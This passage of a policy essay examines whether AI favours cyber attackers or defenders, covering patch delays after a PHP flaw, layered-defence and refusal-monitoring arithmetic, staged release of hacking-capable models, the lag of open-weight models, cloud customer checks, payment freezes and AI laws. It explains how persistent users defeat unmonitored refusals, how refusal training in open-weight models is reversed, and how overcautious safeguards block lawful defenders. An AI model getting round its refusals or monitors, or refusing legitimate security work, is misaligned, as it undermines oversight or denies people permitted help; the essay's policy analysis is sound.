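The turning point is at *q* = 1/(2*m*). If *m* is below one half, *q* never reaches it, and better searching always helps the attacker. After nearly a week, about a quarter of the PHP services whose version was visible had the fix. Browsers usually update themselves, so their *m* is much closer to 1.

Garfinkel and Dafoe's result is a good reason to expect AI to eventually favour the makers of software that is heavily searched for flaws. But it assumes that investment grows on both sides, and it doesn't let us estimate how close any program is to the turning point. Their cyber model covers undiscovered flaws, so it leaves out stolen passwords, deceived employees and published fixes that nobody has installed. My example includes uninstalled fixes but still treats the number of flaws as constant, whereas programmers and their agents keep writing new code with new flaws.

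The example's assumption that searches are independent is also doubtful. Calif and OpenAI reported the same cause on the same day, and attackers with similar models may find the same flaws. This overlap helps defenders who repair quickly, because each repair removes a flaw an attacker would probably have found, but it hurts those who leave a known flaw in place and hope nobody else notices.

### Can several layers of defence stop millions of attempts?

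In *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025), Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology studies what happens when the number of attackers grows enormously. Ordinary automated attacks tend to all succeed or all fail against a given target, because every copy does the same thing. Lohn considers attacking agents clever enough to make each attempt different. He concludes that small increases in the number or quality of defences can make up for exponential increases in the number of attempts.

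The reason is that the layers multiply. Suppose an attacker has to get through *k* layers, such as a password check, a firewall between two networks and an alarm, and each layer independently lets through a share *p* of attempts. The chance that at least one of *N* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*^*k*)^*N*.

If each layer lets through one attempt in ten, an attacker who makes 100 attempts against three layers has about a 10 per cent chance of getting through at least once. If attempts increase a hundredfold to 10,000, success is almost certain, but two more layers bring the chance back to about 10 per cent.

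Layered defense weakens the claim that one gap is enough, because an attacker needs a gap in every layer. But the layers have to be independent, and one stolen administrator password may open all of them. The figure of 100,000 attempts also assumes that an attacker stopped at any layer has to start again from the first. If an intruder can stay where it is and keep trying, it needs about ten attempts for each layer, or 50 for all five. Somebody therefore has to watch for intruders and remove them.

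### Why small organisations can lose ground while the average improves

The total number of break-ins can fall even as poorly defended organisations are broken into more often, so the total alone can make defenders appear to be winning. Suppose that 900 well-defended organisations each have a 10 per cent chance of a break-in this year, and 100 poorly defended ones each have a 20 per cent chance. On average there are 110 break-ins. If AI cuts the first group's risk to 4 per cent and raises the second's to 50 per cent, the total falls to 86, but break-ins in the second group rise from 20 to 50. These numbers are invented, but the same thing could easily happen if clinics and small utilities make up most of the second group.

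AI can find flaws for both groups, but money matters more when it comes to writing and installing the fixes. Google can repair Chrome with its own engineers and send the update to its users. A clinic's website may depend on the PHP Foundation's few contractors to write a fix and on a hosting company to install it. ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* (2026) quotes the consultant Daniel Card as saying that customers on shared servers had to wait for their provider.

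Old software adds to the delay. Nearly 73 per cent of PHP installations were running versions well past the end of support, according to Tom's Hardware. Unusually, the developers provided minimal fixes for three unsupported versions, but only as source code, which a small organisation may not know how to use.

Some large organisations, including London's Metropolitan Police, took their websites offline until they could apply the fix. A water utility can do that with its website, but it can't switch off its pumps for a week to wait for an update. Updating industrial equipment may also mean stopping it and testing it again. For a small utility, removing the equipment's direct connection to the internet is often more useful than trying to patch every flaw, and it doesn't require an AI model.

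According to the Censys figures, most of the visible servers still lacked a free fix for a widely publicised flaw days after the fix was released. The figures do not separate hospitals or utilities from other owners, so they can't show directly that such organisations were slower.

### Are attackers doing anything new?

Sceptics have good evidence that AI has mostly made known methods faster. In July the US government's catalogue of exploited flaws showed no increase for 2026, despite the surge in newly discovered flaws. The Business Times quotes Dustin Childs of the security company Trend Micro: "We just aren't seeing the numbers to back up the doom and gloom prophets."

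Google's later figures, reported in ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026), do show that attackers exploited more flaws, an average of 18 a month between January and August 2026, up from 10.5 in 2025. Zero-days, the flaws unknown to the software's maker, rose only from 8 a month to 11, while the rest, which attackers began exploiting after publication, rose from about 2.5 to 7. This fits Google's suggestion, quoted in TechRadar's *It is possible that threat actors are finding it more accessible* (2026), that attackers may be using AI more to study fixes and announcements than to find new flaws.

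The zero-day figures are less reassuring for August. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026) reports 22 exploited zero-days that month. The monthly average from January to July was about nine. One month doesn't establish a trend, and Google warns that a single campaign can distort such small numbers.

Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam offers two explanations for the small overall rise. Either AI is not yet good enough to find important zero-days on a large scale, or attackers are finding them and keeping them secret. He thinks the second is less likely. The first is hard to reconcile with the thousands of real flaws that Anthropic's models have found, though not all of those would help a criminal. A third possibility is that criminals don't need zero-days while so many computers lack published fixes. If so, attackers might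 turn to zero-days only as defenders get better at installing updates.

PHP2Shell also did less damage than many people feared. Cloudflare, a company that filters web traffic, saw thousands of attempts to exploit it in the ten hours before the fix came out and millions afterwards. Yet according to Card, there were only a few confirmed break-ins three weeks later, mostly through firewalls whose administration pages were open to the internet. Two security companies, Sophos and Palo Alto Networks, withdrew early claims that attackers had used the flaws successfully.

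Ordinary protections probably deserve much of the credit. TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* (2026) quotes Yotam Perkal of Pluto Security, who said the flaws are hard to exploit remotely because a standard feature changes where a program's code sits in memory each time it runs. He said most of the published attack programs did not work reliably on real systems. ConsumerAffairs' *PHP security update* reports that VulnCheck got past this protection on several versions of PHP, but the protection still gave slow organisations more time to install the fix.

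### What data would show the balance shifting?

The number of successful break-ins per thousand attempts would be more informative than the number of published flaws, which would rise whichever side was gaining more. Researchers would need to report the rate separately for large and small organisations, because a combined average would not show the shift described above if the rate fell at banks and rose at clinics.

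Researchers could also compare how long each kind of organisation takes to install a fix with how long attackers take to exploit the flaw. Even a large improvement in finding flaws would help small utilities and clinics little if they still took a month to install fixes. A useful measure of the repair stage is whether maintainers fix flaws faster than new reports arrive. By Anthropic's count, maintainers were falling behind in 2026, with more than six reports for every repair.

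The hardest thing to measure is how many flaws remain undiscovered. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, and counting how many marked fish are in a second catch. Security teams could estimate the number of flaws in a program the same way. If one team finds 40 flaws, another finds 50, and 20 are on both lists, the program has about 40 × 50/20 = 100 flaws, including about 30 that neither team has found. Two teams using the same AI model would find many of the same flaws and so underestimate the total. But if teams with different methods kept finding mostly the same flaws in a widely used program, that would be good evidence that few easy ones were left for an attacker.

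## What could keep models, computing and money from malicious users?

A small group needs a capable model, machines to run it on and money to pay for both, and the supplier of each may be able to refuse. Developers of closed models have the most control, but only until open-weight models catch up, which has lately taken four to seven months. Cloud companies know little about a customer who spends a few hundred dollars. Banks and some cryptocurrency companies can stop a payment if they act before the money is transferred elsewhere.

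### Refusals and account monitoring

In refusal training, a developer gives a model many harmful requests and rewards it for declining them. Separate programs called classifiers scan the conversation and can stop it. The developer can also review an account's conversations together, because a request that seems harmless alone may be one step in an attack.

In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests for forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company chose the test requests, so the refusal rate for requests from real criminals could be quite different.

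Refusals work much better when somebody monitors them. The earlier calculation for an attacker who faces alert defenders also applies here. If a forbidden request succeeds 8.5 per cent of the time and nobody reviews refusals, a user who keeps asking will eventually succeed. The chance of success falls to 48 per cent if one refusal in ten leads the developer to shut the user out, and to 16 per cent if half do.

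Monitoring helped end the Chinese espionage campaign of 2025. Anthropic closed the accounts over about ten days and warned the victims. Criminal groups have also got round the safeguards of commercial models. RUSI's *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* (2026) notes that most documented criminal use of AI has involved closed models. That may be partly because a developer can see misuse of its own service but not what happens on a private machine.

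These safeguards can also wrongly flag lawful users. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards may slow or stop legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. When few users are malicious, even a low error rate can mean that most flagged users are innocent. If one user in 10,000 is malicious, and a classifier catches 90 per cent of malicious users but also flags 1 per cent of everyone else, it flags about 111 innocent people for each malicious one it catches. These rates are invented, but they illustrate why a developer can't simply close every account that its software flags.

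### Release to defenders first

A developer that knows who its customers are can give some of them more access than others. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, mostly companies and open-source projects whose software many people depend on, so that they could look for flaws in it before criminals had a similar model.

OpenAI restricted particular abilities rather than a whole model. Its rulebook for dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, rates a model "Critical" in hacking if it can do either of two things. One is to find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. The other is to invent and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

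OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, announced that the company could not rule out this level for Astra. In further tests, Astra scored 100 per cent on a benchmark of known flaws, but it might have seen some of them in training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, and Astra found two previously unknown flaws while taking it. Outside that test, Astra broke through the protections of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

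OpenAI gave Astra the Critical rating on September 1 but still released it two days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it the most capable model the company has broadly deployed. The public version is meant to refuse advanced hacking work. OpenAI first gave a small group of testers access to that capability and planned to extend access through Daybreak, its programme for vetted security professionals.

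Anthropic's approach depends on a short list of organisations keeping their access secure, and it also denies everyone else the model's harmless uses. OpenAI's lets the public write code and essays with Astra, but its safeguards have to work against anyone who can open an account.

By December, Daybreak had two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for defenders, and Daybreak Red gives fewer customers stronger models for authorised attacks on their own systems. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports that customers must meet extra identity and account-security requirements to use the newest of these models. Before releasing it, OpenAI used it to find at least 81 new flaws in Firefox. OpenAI also used it to prepare patches for 948 possible flaws in the core of Linux, at a cost of $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per flaw.

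Selected access has helped public bodies as well. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* describes a European review of 27 software projects that used several companies' models. The software's maintainers assessed 88 of the possible flaws the review found and confirmed 95 per cent of them. Poland's cyber agency used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in widely used network equipment, and confirmed that the manufacturer's fixes stopped attacks the agency had already observed.

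Defenders outside these programmes are worse off. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many had faced high refusal rates across the leading models. Even some researchers inside Daybreak Blue complain that its limits put them behind attackers who use unrestricted open-weight models, according to The Vanguard USA.

Access also has to reach the organisations that need it most. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for essential services. In December, OpenAI and Amazon's cloud business made a smaller offer of up to $25 million in credits, at $50,000 per customer. That is enough for 500 organisations, but the United States alone has 150,000 water systems. Most of those systems serve few customers and probably have nobody who could use the credits.

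### What can four to seven months buy?

Withholding a closed model delays criminals only until an open-weight model can do the same things. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones, based on two kinds of test. On 70 short hacking tasks, the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it. On longer simulated attacks, it matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because it has only a few such simulations.

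If hacking horizons keep doubling every 4.7 months, a model four to seven months behind the best closed model can manage tasks about 36 to 55 per cent as long, which may be enough for a criminal with easy targets.

Later results mostly fit the estimate. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that America's National Institute of Standards and Technology put GLM-5.3, released in August, about four months behind. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 turned software flaws into working attacks in 12 per cent of attempts, close to the 14 per cent for Mythos. But in Irregular's tests it completed only 3 of 13 simulated attacks, whereas GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a similar but not identical assessment.

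The delay also depends on the skill. British and American government testers found that Kimi K3, another open-weight model, beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin at developing exploits, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. AISI had warned that its estimate of the delay did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the large jump that closed models made in April. If open-weight models keep to that estimate, ones as capable as Astra should appear between January and April 2027.

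That is long enough to repair an individual flaw. PHP's developers took 71 days to fix theirs, and a clinic that installs updates once a month might need another 30, for a total of 101 days, or just under four months. The time is far too short to clear the whole backlog, which would take maintainers almost four years at the recent rate, or to replace old equipment in hospitals and water plants. It would therefore be best used to fix the few flaws that would do the most damage.

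Refusal training gives little protection in an open-weight model, because people with the parameters can often reverse it easily, according to AISI. GLM-5.3 didn't refuse any of the offensive tasks in Irregular's tests. Open-weight models are also cheap. AISI estimates that a long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for the older closed models. An amateur with $1,000 could pay for 21 attempts with GLM-5.2 or about 840 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model got less far.

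### Who is renting the computers?

A group that downloads a large open-weight model still has to run it somewhere. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that cloud computing providers adopt know-your-customer (KYC) checks like those that make it harder to launder money through banks. Customers who wanted more than a set amount of computing power would have to prove their identity and state their purpose, and the provider would keep records and report suspicious activity.

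Large cloud companies now do little more than confirm that a payment card or bank account works and ask business customers for a tax or registration number. In January 2024, the US Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a stricter rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, which would make American providers verify their foreign customers. The bureau also wanted providers' foreign resellers to run the same checks, since customers could otherwise avoid them by buying from a reseller.

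The rule seems to have stalled. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, still listed it as proposed in March 2025, and the department does not appear to have issued a final version since. Even a final version would not have covered a small group of Americans renting machines in the United States, because the rule was about foreign customers.

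The customer identity checks proposed by the Commerce Department would have imposed costs on honest companies. Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, a law firm's summary, lists internal and outside audits, government approval of each provider's identification programme, and civil and criminal penalties. It also warns that the proposal's definition of covered services was broad enough to include domain-name look-up. Such costs weigh most on small firms, which make up most of the membership of i2Coalition, the trade group that wrote *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024).

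Many proposals apply only to large customers, and a small group is not one. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives a formula for measuring use in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic sums a chip performs:

FLOP = peak FLOP per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips.

Eight chips that can each do 10^15 FLOP per second, running at 40 per cent of capacity for 30 days, do about 8 × 10^21 FLOP. California's threshold for a frontier model is 10^26 FLOP of training, about 12,000 times as much. A threshold low enough to cover a group with eight such chips would also cover thousands of university laboratories and start-ups. A threshold in dollars has the same problem. GPT-6.2 Astra's typical takeover of AISI's hardened network cost $168, according to Help Net Security, and the hacker who breached more than 100 companies spent about $5,000.

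Customers can also split their work among several providers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* therefore suggests that providers share information, but they would report to the government only twice a year, and the $5,000 campaign lasted less than a month. Providers could instead look for unusual patterns of use as they happen. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) considers this possible for tasks that use a lot of computing, such as hunting for software flaws, but doubts that malicious use will always stand out from other use.

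Identity checks are least effective against stolen accounts, because the real customer has already passed them. Spending limits and quick alerts work better in these cases, and they also protect the victim from a six-figure bill. A group might seek computing through an account in its own name, a careless reseller or a stolen login. If each route independently fails nine times in ten, 27 per cent of groups that try all three will still find one that works.

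The HACCA researchers suggest that providers match their response to the evidence. At early signs of trouble, a provider could suspend a customer's login or slow that customer's machines. Cutting the power to a group of computers would require strong evidence of a major threat, because innocent customers may depend on the same equipment. With KYC checks, the provider and the police would know whom to look for. These checks are more useful against an operation that needs hundreds of machines for a year than against one that needs eight machines for a weekend.

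### Where can somebody stop a payment?

Banks have to identify their customers, and they can delay a suspicious payment or freeze an account. Cryptocurrency has no central institution that does this, so control depends mainly on exchanges, which can refuse a customer, and stablecoin issuers, which can freeze coins. Marino and Juels also count companies that hold customers' private keys as a point of control.

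These controls saved most of the money in the Bangladesh Bank theft and almost half in the Binance theft, where the thieves quickly moved most of the rest out of reach.

Agents could make it more important to freeze money quickly. *Autonomous AI Agents and Financial Crime*, by TRM Labs, a company that sells tracing software, warns that an agent could spread money over dozens of addresses before a person noticed. If half of the money that is still freezable moves out of reach every *h* hours, the share an issuer can save after *t* hours is 2^(−*t*/*h*). A freeze after one hour would save 71 per cent if *h* is two hours, but only 6 per cent if an agent cuts *h* to 15 minutes.

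The rules generally treat an agent-run wallet like any other. Allen and colleagues summarise 2013 guidance from the US Treasury's financial-crime office, which distinguishes people who only use virtual currency from businesses that exchange or issue it. Only the businesses count as money transmitters and have the duties of one. A person who gives an agent a private key therefore does not have to register the wallet or tell anyone that software controls it. But if the agent sells its coins through a regulated exchange, the exchange has to identify the person or company behind the account.

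Researchers have proposed several additions, most of them untested.

| Measure | Who suggests it | Main weakness against a small group |
|---|---|---|
| Let only registered agents open accounts or make payments above a set size | The HACCA researchers | A member can lend the agent an account |
| Watch for agents that rent machines in unusual patterns | Qu and colleagues | Honest companies' agents may do the same |
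| Charge fully automated users more, or require a human check | Qu and colleagues | The group has people who can pass the check |
| Build an off switch into smart contracts that agents create | Marino and Juels | A malicious owner can leave it out |
| Secure the whole system around a model, for instance with proof that an approved program ran unchanged | Allen and colleagues | It protects only those who ask for the proof |

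Most of these measures would work better against an agent that has no owner or misbehaves than against one that a criminal controls. The same is true of TRM Labs' advice to cap an agent's spending and have a person approve risky transfers.

Payment controls also affect malicious users' income more than their spending. A bank is unlikely to question a $168 bill for computing, but a criminal who collects a ransom of several million dollars has to convert it into ordinary money somewhere. Large sums are hard to cash without the larger platforms, which the HACCA researchers expect to comply with new rules more readily than small ones. Freezing the proceeds keeps criminals from using them to pay for more agents, but it does not stop a saboteur who has savings and wants no payment.

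### What must developers do by law?

The European Union's AI Act imposes the widest duties on developers. It presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which lists large-scale cyberattacks among the risks to assess. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to order a model off the European market.

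The Act also applies to open-weight models above the threshold, but an order to withdraw one would not delete copies people had already downloaded.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with over 10^26 FLOP must publish, and follow, a plan for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

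The law's definition of catastrophic risk fits agents better than it fits small groups. It covers a cyberattack that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage, if a model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. It might not cover an attack by a gang that directed its agents closely, or a hundred separate attacks on small hospitals.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, resembles California's law but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Neither state requires a developer to check its customers' identities or to keep a dangerous model from the public. The laws mainly give information to officials, who might then hear of a new kind of misuse within days instead of reading about it in a company's report months later.

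### Privacy, concentrated power and open research

Identity checks and monitoring create records of what people do with computers. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* cites an American think tank's view that know-your-customer (KYC) checks for cloud services conflict with privacy rules. Collecting less data is one response to this concern. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a proposal by Egan and Heim in which providers count the hours each customer uses chips, without looking at the customer's data or code. Another option is software that scans activity and keeps a record only when it detects a particular kind of misuse with fairly high confidence.

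The first option protects privacy well but would miss a group that needs little computing. The second could catch such a group, but only by having software examine everybody's work. A database of customers' passports would also attract thieves. There is a good case for strictly checking people who want unrestricted hacking models, but a much weaker one for checking everyone who rents a server.

Restricted release also gives a few companies a lot of power. OpenAI and Anthropic decide who counts as a defender, and their early customers include NATO and some of the world's largest companies. Supporters of the practice reply that the advantage is temporary because open-weight models catch up within months. But if every new model goes to the same organisations first, they are always months ahead. An outside body could address part of the objection by setting the criteria for access and hearing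 appeals from those refused. This would not deal with the developers' own access, and the attack on Hugging Face came from inside a developer.

Supporters of open-weight models argue that restrictions would hurt defenders too. Metz reports in *A hacking competition shows the power of China's approach to AI* that the security company Tenzai used Z.ai's open-weight models to win a three-month contest to find flaws in the networks of banks, airlines and government agencies. AISI adds that organisations can run such models without sending their data to anyone, that developers can't change or withdraw them, and that some safety research is impossible without the parameters. A hospital, for example, could use an open-weight model on patient records without sharing them.

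These are good reasons not to ban open-weight models, and a ban in one country would not remove models published in another. They are weaker reasons to publish every new model as soon as it is ready. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks for extra safety tests. A longer delay for models with strong hacking skills would make researchers wait, but it would give software maintainers more time to fix the vulnerabilities those models can find.
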